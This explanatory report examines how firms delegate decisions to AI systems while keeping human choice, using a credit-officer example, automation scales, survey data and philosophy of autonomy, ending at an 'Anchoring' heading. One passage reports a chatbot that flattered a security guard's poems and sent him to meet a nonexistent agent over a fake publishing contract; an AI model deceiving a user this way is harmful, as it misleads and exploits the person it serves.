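# Delegating business decisions to AI systems while keeping human choice over their recommendations

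## What does a firm hand over when an AI system advises or decides?

Delegating a business decision to an AI system means giving software some or all of the authority to make a decision that an employee used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, what price to charge, or which supplier to pay. The practice is older than the current technology. Lenders began using statistical credit scores in the late 1950s, and airlines have used software since the 1980s to work out how many cheap seats to sell. In the 2020s, software became able to handle a wider range of decisions. Large language models can process contracts and CVs, and AI agents, which can act as well as advise, can send payments.

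Most firms keep a person in the process. Typically, the software makes a recommendation and an employee, the reviewer, accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. A recommendation is any output that favours one option, including a score or a ranking, and an override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from it. Whether the reviewer still decides anything depends on which parts of the decision the firm has handed over.

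### The steps of a decision

Firms divided decisions among people long before they gave parts of them to software. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen (1983) distinguished four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. They argued that large organisations usually separate the people who ratify and monitor from those who initiate and implement. For AI, it helps to distinguish six steps: gathering information, forming options, recommending, choosing, executing and reviewing.

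A credit officer at a firm that lends to small businesses might see an AI recommendation to approve or decline each application. A person or a system first has to collect the bank statements, tax returns and credit record. The next step is to identify the options, which could also include offering a smaller sum, asking for a guarantor or requesting another document. Recommending means proposing one of these options, and choosing means committing the lender to one. Executing means paying out the money or sending the refusal, and reviewing means using audits, complaints and default rates to check whether the decision was good.

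The lender can delegate any of these steps without the others. Software can collect the documents and pay out the money while the officer does everything in between. In other cases, software decides who gets the loan and the officer telephones the applicant with the news, though an onlooker in the branch would probably say that the officer had decided. Even when the officer makes the choice, software that gathers the facts and lists the options has already narrowed what there is to choose from.

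*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) sorts delegated authority in supply chains by stage in much the same way. An agent may interpret information, for instance by flagging a supplier as risky, while people check the interpretation and set the objectives. It may plan and execute, for instance by reordering stock within limits that people define. Or it may coordinate, assigning tasks among several decision-makers while people step in when necessary. Trumpler and colleagues think coordination has the most influence over how the whole system behaves.

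### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from a 1978 report on undersea robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT. Sound travels slowly through water and carries little data, so an operator on the surface cannot steer every movement of a vehicle on the seabed, and the vehicle's computer has to do part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing it. In the version that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

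1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
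10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The largest change for a reviewer comes between level 5, where an action needs their approval, and level 6, where it goes ahead unless they stop it.

A single scale of automation is awkward for a system that does one part of a job thoroughly and another not at all, such as software that assembles a perfect loan file but suggests nothing. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high. A lender might automate acquisition and analysis almost completely, selection partly and implementation hardly at all. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each level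 first by its effect on the operator (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill) and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of errors. Their model has no separate function for reviewing results afterwards, which for a firm is a distinct step that it can also delegate.

With AI agents, someone must also decide what the tasks are. Trumpler and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, defined by where the agent takes over primary responsibility. At the lowest level the agent only carries out tasks. At the second it forms the tasks, at the third it breaks a goal down into smaller goals, and at the top two it interprets the goal itself. The human owns the goal at every level. But suppose the credit officer tells an agent to clear the backlog by Friday without raising expected losses. An agent that interprets this goal also decides what counts as backlog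 and which measure of loss applies, before any application gets an answer.

Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that may approve loans of up to $50,000 but stops to ask about each one has wide authority and little autonomy. More autonomy does not reliably improve results. When the researchers simulated the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which each link of a supply chain orders stock from the next, autonomy was only weakly related to cost. Links further from the customer did better with more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse.

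Managers and regulators mostly use coarser terms. With a person *in the loop*, the software cannot act until that person approves. With a person *on the loop*, the software acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With people *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can stop it in time. These terms describe where a person is in the process, but not how much that person understands. Researchers on human performance have an older use of "out of the loop" that describes a lack of understanding. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) applied it to operators who are at their posts but have lost track of what the automation is doing.

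### The credit officer at four levels

The lender could connect the same model to the same applications in at least four ways.

| Level of delegation | What the software does | What the credit officer does | If the officer does nothing | Nearest Sheridan–Verplank level | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows a recommendation beside the file | Reads the file, decides and enters the decision | The application waits | 4 | In the loop |
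| Approval | Prepares the decision and the letter | Confirms or overrides | The application waits | 5 | In the loop |
| Veto | Schedules the decision for the end of the day | Stops the ones that look wrong | The recommendation takes effect | 6 | On the loop |
| Audit | Decides, pays out or refuses, and logs the result | Checks a sample afterwards and corrects errors | The decision stands | 7 or 8 | Out of the loop for the single loan |

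The same model, with the same accuracy, data and scores, could be used in every row of the table, so knowing how good the model is does not settle who decides. A lender could truthfully say "A person reviews our lending decisions" at every level. Lenders can also mix the levels, for example by auditing small loans with strong scores and requiring a person's approval for large or doubtful ones.

### Formal and real authority

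*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a distinction that the table lacks. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. Different people can hold them when the person with the right to decide knows less than the person making the proposal, a situation the paper analyses with an economic model. A credit committee that meets for an hour a week may hold every formal power over lending and still approve nearly everything an experienced officer proposes, often sensibly, because the officer has read the files. When an AI system makes the proposals, the officer is in the committee's position, with the formal right to decide but less real authority than before.

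At the advice, approval and veto levels, the officer has formal authority to refuse any recommendation. How much real authority the officer has depends on time, information and standing. If 200 applications arrive in an eight-hour day, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. An officer who cannot form a view in that time has little real authority, despite having the right to decide.

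Much of the control that the officer loses goes to the people who chose the training data, wrote the list of options and set the cut-off score, rather than to the machine. If the lender's risk department raises the cut-off and the officer keeps following the recommendations, the department has in effect turned down every applicant who scores between the old cut-off and the new one, even though the refusals don't name it.

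### What firms delegate in late 2026

Many firms don't use AI, so they delegate nothing to it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of all American businesses used AI in August 2026. Among companies with 250 or more employees, 42% did, up from 33% in January. Most other figures come from surveys of executives at large organisations, and the companies behind those surveys often sell AI or advice about it.

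The survey that asks most directly about decisions is from the consulting firm EY (2026), which reported in December that 41% of organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. EY ran it with Oxford Economics among 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for customer-facing tasks. Fewer organisations let agents commit their money or signature, with 21% allowing agents to start financial transactions and 19% allowing them to sign and execute contracts. Real-time oversight covered most or all agents at 52% of organisations, and 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

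The 41% is probably too high for firms in general. If both it and the Census figure were right, almost every large company using AI at all would let agents settle material questions. "Make or approve" is also a broad phrase, covering anything from choosing a supplier to approving another system's work.

A survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne found higher numbers using a looser question. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported the answers of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and did not name a sponsor. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. These figures reflect what managers believe their own teams are running. Of the respondents, 37% said AI had caused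 confusion about who owns a decision.

Other surveys found much more caution. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), from a trade outlet that covers payments and runs its own research arm, reported in July that every wholesale firm it surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up, with no power to execute. This is a clear case of delegation by step. It is hard to reconcile with the Vanson Bourne numbers, but the surveys covered different industries and asked different questions. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including long-established process automation, while PYMNTS asked what agents have access to. A year earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found that 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents with core processes, while 43% trusted them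 only with limited or routine tasks. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services paid for that survey.

Several much-quoted figures measure how widely firms use agents but give little indication of how much authority those agents have. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% of the 1,667 executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics between April and June 2026 said that agents act across workflows. Anthropic, which sells agents, reported that 57% of organisations used them for multi-stage workflows. An agent can complete ten stages of a workflow and still need a person's approval at the end. Many leaders expect agents to become more independent. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of those surveyed expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with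 humans overseeing them.

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asks firms whether they let AI agents make one narrow decision: to put code or system changes into live use ("production") based on automated tests alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents either allowed this or were building toward it in July 2026, compared with 56% in August. The August figure combines 32% who already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who were working toward it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

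It is unclear how reliable the drop is, because VentureBeat surveyed its own readers and panel members, who chose whether to respond, and only 140 took part in August. The August group had a larger share of final purchasing decision-makers than the July group, but the figure also fell among them, from 88% to 61%. An earlier VentureBeat survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, had found a figure of two-thirds, so July may have been unusually high. Respondents did have a reason for caution. Among firms that test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one AI feature or agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Plumb notes that the data do not show why firms pulled back.

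Few large companies publicly disclose this delegation as a risk. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Four companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged "loss of human agency", which Saeri and colleagues define to include handing key decisions to AI systems.

### What people want to keep

Surveys of executives show what organisations permit, which may differ from what the people doing the work would choose. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks from home and working life. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each area of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents would hand over the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. They would hand over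 the entire task in 11.1% of answers about workplace tasks, compared with 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for travel.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from manual to automatic misses distinctions people make. They separate *execution* (how much of the task the AI does), *collaboration* (how far the person stays involved), *leadership* (how much the AI directs the work) and *authority* (whether important actions still need a person's approval). The ratings give this some support. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted more automation, but how much collaboration they thought a task needed had no detectable relation to how much of it they would automate. One respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". For the credit officer, that would mean approving the large loans and auditing the rest.

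Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern bounded autonomy and say that participants often favoured it. But in their count of the written answers, only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final say, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or take the action. People may leave their veto unstated because they assume they have one, and 66.2% of answers asked for help or joint work, which implies that the person is still present. Still, a system designed only around respondents' explicit requests would rarely include an approval step.

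These tasks were hypothetical and mostly concerned the respondents' own affairs, and 61.9% of the sample had a positive attitude to AI. Employees deciding on an employer's behalf may want to delegate more or less. The closest comparison that Wheeler and colleagues cite is a 2025 audit by Yijia Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that audit most often preferred an equal partnership with AI and, for nearly half of the tasks, wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Preferences may also change with use. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, but a one-time survey cannot show whether using AI changed their preferences or whether people who already wanted more automation were more likely to try it.

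## When has a person chosen to follow a recommendation, and when has it pushed them?

Suppose a bakery asks the small-business lender for $40,000 and the AI system recommends approval. Three credit officers each get the file and approve the loan. The weighing officer reads the bank statements and tax returns, considers the recommendation and concludes that the bakery can repay. The deferring officer barely opens the file. This officer once compared a year of recommendations with what borrowers later did, found the recommendations more reliable than the officer's own judgment, and adopted a policy of following them. The fearful officer has doubts about the bakery but approves anyway, because an officer who overrides the system has to justify it to a manager and takes the blame for any lost business.

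The three approvals would look identical in the lender's records, and all three officers had the same formal authority to refuse. But the officers reached their decisions differently.

### Responding to reasons and endorsing motives

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) compares the two main philosophical accounts of what makes a decision a person's own and applies them to recommender systems, the software that suggests news, videos and products.

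According to one account, a person has chosen to follow a recommendation only if the decision responds to reasons. For John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), this means that the process that produced the decision must be able to recognise strong reasons to act differently, and to act on them, in a fairly broad range of circumstances. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates a failure with an agoraphobic person who sees someone in the street in need of rescue and accepts that there is good reason to go out and help, but finds it extremely hard to do it. The fearful officer has a milder version of this problem.

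On the other account, reflective endorsement, a decision is a person's own if it comes from motives they accept as theirs. Philosophers disagree about which motives count. Harry Frankfurt looked to desires, Gary Watson to judgments about what is valuable, and Michael Bratman to long-term plans. The deferring officer's decisions fit Bratman's version well, because following the system is a plan the officer made and still supports. The fearful officer's decisions probably fit all three versions badly, because few people endorse being afraid of their manager.

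Both accounts have known weaknesses. Endorsement can itself be the product of someone else's influence. If a lender trains new officers from their first day to trust the system, they may defer to it wholeheartedly without ever having had a chance to think otherwise. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that Frankfurt's account also seems to count addicts as autonomous as long as they want their craving to move them. Responsiveness to reasons handles these cases better, but its defenders struggle to find a non-arbitrary way to separate influences that undermine autonomy from those that are just part of life. It can also demand too much, since nobody remembers every relevant fact or works out every probability. Bonicalzi and colleagues don't choose between the two accounts, but point to mixed ones, in which a person must both endorse a motive and be able to step back from it and change their mind.

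### Persuasion, coercion and hidden influence

A different approach starts from whoever is doing the influencing. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants the sales team to work longer hours. The manager could argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts earn more commission, or could offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion because they appeal openly to the staff's own judgment. Threatening to fire anyone who goes home would be coercion because it leaves only one acceptable option, though the staff would still know what is happening and decide to give in. Manipulation is hidden influence that steers people's decisions without their understanding how.

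A lender that wanted fewer overrides could show officers how often past overrides ended in default, or threaten to dismiss those who override too much. It could also quietly redesign the screen to bury the details that tend to make officers hesitate.

Hidden influence counts as manipulation even when it improves the decision. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who plans an evening of drinking and agrees that it is a bad idea. Friends who secretly arrange for this person to see articles about alcohol and weight gain are manipulating them, though into a better choice, while friends who openly wave martinis around are only tempting them. By the same reasoning, a lender could not use lower default rates to show that a screen isn't manipulative, though it might still argue that the manipulation was worth it.

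Some philosophers think manipulation can be open, and Anne Barnhill gives the example of a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognizes the guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. This reply seems too hasty, because an officer can know that a flashing red warning is meant to cause anxiety and still be too anxious to think clearly.

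The account also has two limits that matter inside a firm. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, so a misleading screen that nobody planned does not manipulate anyone, however strongly it affects the officers. The fearful officer isn't manipulated either, because nothing is hidden, so a firm could remove every hidden influence from its software and still have a whole department of fearful officers. Whether the fearful officer is coerced depends on the alternatives. Most people can accept an awkward conversation with a manager, but losing a job may not be acceptable, especially to someone with no other job prospects.

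Nudges fall somewhere between these categories. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term for any feature of how options appear that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts some dishes at eye level, and loan software nudges loan officers when it opens with "approve" already selected. Susser and colleagues think that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are harmless, but that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. Sunstein's test is whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" involves a value judgment. Sunstein's test is still useful for loan software, because a tired officer may click the selected button without reflecting,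 even though it is in plain view and perhaps nobody meant any harm by it.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep such control, but not on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person present, or "in the loop", is not enough. The person may lack the information to influence the process, or may control one part of it but not the parts that matter morally. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza and intended to apply beyond weapons.

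The *tracking* condition requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false, so a correct answer is not enough. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It gave good results but failed when someone showed it a husky in the snow.

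The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The choice that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of acting responsibly at the wheel, but chose to drink earlier, knowing they would drive afterward.

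### Two working tests

Tracking suggests a practical way to tell the credit officers apart. Instead of looking at the approval itself, one can ask what each officer would have done if something had been different, changing one thing at a time:

- **The evidence test:** would the decision have changed if the evidence had changed and the recommendation had not?
- **The recommendation test:** would the decision have changed if the recommendation had changed and the evidence had not?

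The evidence has to change enough that the decision should change too. A strong application should still be approved if one month's sales are slightly worse, so an officer who approves it has not failed to respond to the evidence. A single case is also weak evidence of responsiveness, which is a tendency across a range of cases.

The two answers have to be read together.

| Does a change in evidence alter the decision? | Does a change in the recommendation alter it? | Likely explanation |
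|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person decides from the file, and the recommendation makes no difference |
| Yes | Yes | The person treats the recommendation as advice |
| No | Yes | The recommendation settles the decision |
| No | No | Something else settles it, such as a sales target or a habit of approving everything |

If the system is accurate, its recommendation is evidence about the borrower, and someone whose decision never changes with the recommendation is ignoring useful evidence. So a "yes" on the recommendation test is worrying only when the answer to the evidence test is "no".

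Suppose the bakery's file also contains a letter showing that its largest customer, a hotel, has gone bankrupt, and the system still recommends approval. The weighing officer refuses, or at least asks how the bakery will replace the income. The deferring officer approves, as the policy requires. The fearful officer also approves, but feels worse about it than before.

Then restore the original file and change the recommendation to "decline". The weighing officer takes a second look and might go either way, depending on how strong the file is. The deferring officer declines. So does the fearful officer, because approving the loan would now be the override that needs explaining. (An officer who was afraid of missing a lending target would approve in every version. In that case the pressure comes from the target, and the recommendation is beside the point.)

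The tests distinguish the weighing officer from the deferring and fearful officers, but they don't distinguish those two from each other. They show what influences a decision, but not whether the person has a good reason to let it. They also concern things that did not happen, so nobody can determine the answers from a single approval. This report later discusses how to run the tests on real reviewers.

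### Why defer to a better judge?

The deferring officer has a strong defence. Suppose the system judges 90% of applicants correctly and the officer judges 80% correctly. An officer who backs their own view whenever it differs from the system's will be right 80% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time by following the system. It is unclear why a lender or a borrower should want an officer who passes the evidence test but makes twice as many mistakes.

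The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when it makes sense to defer like this. In *The Problem of Authority*, he considers what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Robert Paul Wolff had claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Gur (2024) re-examines the dispute over that claim in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. Raz answers this kind of worry by arguing that authority can be a service. An authority is justified to the extent that people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Its directives should rest on those same reasons and should replace the person's own assessment, rather than be weighed as one more consideration.

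The last point explains why the deferring officer doesn't reopen each file. Someone who consults a better judge and then weighs the answer against their own inferior opinion loses part of the benefit. Raz was writing about people and institutions that claim a right to obedience, which a credit model does not, but his reasoning about when to rely on someone else's judgment still applies fairly well.

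It also shows where the deferring officer's policy goes wrong. If the system had the letter about the hotel and still recommended approval, a better judge than the officer has already considered the bad news, and the officer has little reason to interfere. If the letter arrived after the system had scored the application, the recommendation no longer rests on all the reasons that apply to the loan, and 90% accuracy on complete files is weak evidence that it is right. So a "no" on the evidence test can be sensible when the system had the evidence, but Raz's account doesn't justify it when the system didn't.

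Raz's account also requires that people who defer to an authority be able to know it is legitimate, meaning that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, so philosophers have not settled how much of it to keep. In lending, the condition would be only half satisfied, because a lender finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but rarely whether the people it refused would have. A loan officer who defers to the system can therefore have good grounds for trusting its approvals but much weaker grounds for trusting its refusals.

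Accuracy may not be the only consideration either. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, observe that people sometimes think it important to make a decision themselves even though another method would produce a better outcome. Elected officials may refuse to hand a question to experts for this reason. A routine $40,000 loan seems unlikely to be such a decision, though dismissing someone might be.

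### Choosing to defer and drifting into it

The deferring officer has made an earlier decision that the fearful one has not. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call it a second-order decision, meaning a choice of strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier, such as delegating to someone else or adopting a fixed rule. They suggest, as a rough generalisation, that rational people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes. On that basis, thinking carefully about every application would be a poor use of an officer's day if a good system could settle most of them.

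The best reply to the objection is to apply the evidence test to the policy as well as to the loan, by asking whether the officer would stop deferring if the evidence about the system changed. The deferring officer adopted the policy after studying the system's record, and would presumably drop it if a new audit found that defaults had doubled. The fearful officer would keep deferring, because a bad audit doesn't change who has to explain an override unless the lender changes that too. So the deferring officer has chosen to follow the recommendations, while the fearful officer is being pushed by them and by the manager who backs them.

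A person who chooses to defer is still responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly decided to rely on it. The deferring officer is likewise answerable for the bakery loan, having decided to adopt the policy.

It also matters whether the officer's policy is a rule or a presumption. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule, which allows no exceptions, from a presumption, which holds unless something rebuts it. "Always follow the system" is a rule. "Follow the system unless the file contains something important that it has not seen" is a presumption, and an officer who works by it would catch the late letter about the hotel. A presumption takes more effort, because someone has to look for exceptions. But it seems clearly better for a deferring officer, since it keeps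 most of the benefit of the system's accuracy and passes the evidence test where that matters most.

Wanting to avoid blame doesn't show that someone was pushed. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit treat relief from responsibility as an ordinary reason to delegate. They cite the sixteenth-century political thinker Jean Bodin, who defended an independent judiciary partly because it let a monarch avoid the blame for unpopular but necessary decisions. But unlike the monarch, who could set up the arrangement, the fearful officer has to work within one that the lender set up.

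Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also acknowledge that people rarely make second-order decisions self-consciously, and think this is often fortunate. If only a deliberate, well-documented decision to defer counted as choosing, hardly anyone would qualify. It seems better to ask whether the person would change the policy in response to bad news than whether it began with a formal choice. An officer who slipped into trusting the system, but who reads the quarterly default figures and would react to them, does reasonably well on this test.

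The officer must also be able to act on what they learn. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) similarly argues that human approval in research is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. An officer who never sees default figures can't revise a policy of deferring to the AI, however open-minded they are.

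### Picking, choosing and opting

In a 1977 paper, the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when their preferences between the options determine which they take. They pick when they have no preference between them. A blog post about Ullmann-Margalit's work (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives the example of a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes, for whom deliberating would make no sense.

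If two suppliers offer the same paper at the same price and with the same delivery date, a buyer who takes whichever one the software lists first gives up nothing that matters. Approving or refusing a loan is different, because there are reasons to prefer one over the other. But people also pick without weighing reasons when a decision is too large or confusing to face, according to Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit. A loan officer with a long queue may start to treat approval and refusal as interchangeable.

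Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) deals with the other extreme. It suggests that ordinary decision theory, like Newtonian physics, works for medium-sized things and may fail for the very small and the very large. She called the clearest kind of big decision *opting*. A person who opts knowingly takes a step that will transform them and that they can't undo, and the option they rejected continues to matter to them. She contrasted opting with *converting*, in which a new outlook takes hold of someone, and with *drifting*, in which a person takes one small step after another without noticing that they add up to a commitment.

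Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* is about private decisions that change the person who makes them, so approving a bakery loan isn't opting. A lender's decision to stop training people to assess loans comes closer, because after some years it might have nobody left who could take the work back. But calling that opting stretches a concept about persons to cover a company.

A person can also drift into following recommendations without ever deciding to. An officer might read every file in January, skim the low-risk ones by March and open hardly any by June. By then, the approvals would look just like those of an officer who had studied the system's record and chosen to defer to it, even though this officer had never studied that record.

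### The Illusion of Opting

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI makes this kind of drift more common while hiding it. In one example, a chatbot praised the poems that a security guard in Guangdong wrote in his spare time. It offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a real place in his town to meet an agent who did not exist. In Ji's other example, which involves no such deception, a student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

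In Ji's view, people need time to form an idea of the future they want, test it, argue with it and revise it. AI systems can shorten that process by turning vague hopes into a ranked, confidently presented plan before the person has worked out what the plan would mean for them. When the person then accepts the plan, it looks like a choice from the outside. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, and argues that it can occur even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure.

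That last claim is useful for thinking about reviewers. Neither having five options on a screen nor not being rushed shows that an officer would have responded to different evidence, though both might suggest that the officer made a choice.

Ji's claim that AI creates this illusion "at unprecedented scale and intensity" is empirical, but Ji offers no new data to support it. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people want from life. Showing that AI does so in a more damaging way would need a comparison, for example between students who planned their careers with a chatbot and students who used a human adviser.

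Ji's account of converting is also shaky. Ji describes converting as coercive, but then applies the term to people who come to accept a future shaped by AI as their own, apparently without anyone forcing them. Ullmann-Margalit's notes to *Big Decisions* quote William James, who thought that love, ambition or patriotic devotion could convert a person. These can overwhelm people without coercing them. If converting need not be coercive, Ji needs another reason to think that the converted person has been wronged.

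If really opting and only seeming to opt can look alike, and even feel alike to the person involved, it is hard to tell which has occurred. The evidence test helps with a loan, because one can say what different evidence would look like. It helps much less with a choice of career, because part of what matters is how the person will change, and nobody has evidence of that beforehand.

Ji also writes about the people whose lives are at stake, and criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professionals who use AI systems. The bakery's owner, whose next ten years may depend on the loan, is closer to Ji's subject than the credit officers are. The idea of drift is still useful for understanding the officers' decisions, though the language of life-changing choice mostly doesn't fit them.

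### The firm's choice and the employee's

A firm can freely choose a policy that leaves its employees no choice. Suppose the lender's directors study two years of results and then require officers to follow the system on every loan under $50,000. The directors have considered the evidence, and they can reverse the policy if the results get worse. But the officers would fail the evidence test on each of these loans, because they are following the lender's orders.

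This arrangement could still satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, managers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. So people may control the lender's decisions even if its credit officers don't. Control also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In one of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what the commander wants. Similarly, a lender could have full control of a system that treats its applicants badly.

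Conversely, a lender might install the software without setting a policy on when to follow it, leaving each officer to work that out. One officer might then choose to defer to the software, while another might gradually start doing so without deciding to.

It matters whose choice it was, because the officer's name is on the approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system's operators have a duty to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A pilot who never checks a faulty system may be responsible for an accident it causes, but if the pilot couldn't have found the fault, the people who built or maintained the system are responsible. By the same reasoning, if directors require an officer to follow every recommendation, the directors should be blamed for a bad one, not the officer.

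Sometimes nobody is in a position to take responsibility. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes avoiding such responsibility gaps as the point of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The lender could easily repeat this mistake. Its risk department might know that the system is unreliable for businesses less than two years old, but assume that the officers catch those cases. The officers might know that they answer for each approval, but assume that the system handles new businesses as well as old ones. If the bakery opened last spring, all three of them could have approved its loan without anyone who understood the risk considering it.

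## Why do people approve AI advice they could have improved on?

The deferring officer had a good reason to follow the system, because it assessed applicants better than the officer could. Following advice is *overreliance* when the person's own judgment would have been better. For example, an officer might approve the bakery's loan without opening the file, but would have refused it after reading the letter about the hotel. That officer has overrelied on the system. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that would have improved the decision.

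Researchers attribute some approvals of improvable AI advice to poor attention or faulty reasoning, but others of their explanations apply even to a reviewer who reasons perfectly well.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in research on aviation. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a credit officer approves a loan to a failing business on the system's recommendation. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when the officer overlooks a forged bank statement because no warning appeared. Errors of omission are harder for a lender to count because they leave no record of wrong advice that the officer accepted.

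Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They traced these errors to the way people divide limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people may think the system is a better judge than they are, and that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

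In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission among 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the reversals in this study may have been ordinary inconsistency, because people don't always give the same estimate two weeks apart and no group repeated the task without the AI for comparison.

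The experts had limited time for half of the images, which didn't make the reversals more common but did make the resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had felt confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. An officer's confidence in an AI-assisted approval may therefore be poor evidence that the officer checked it.

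### Anchoring

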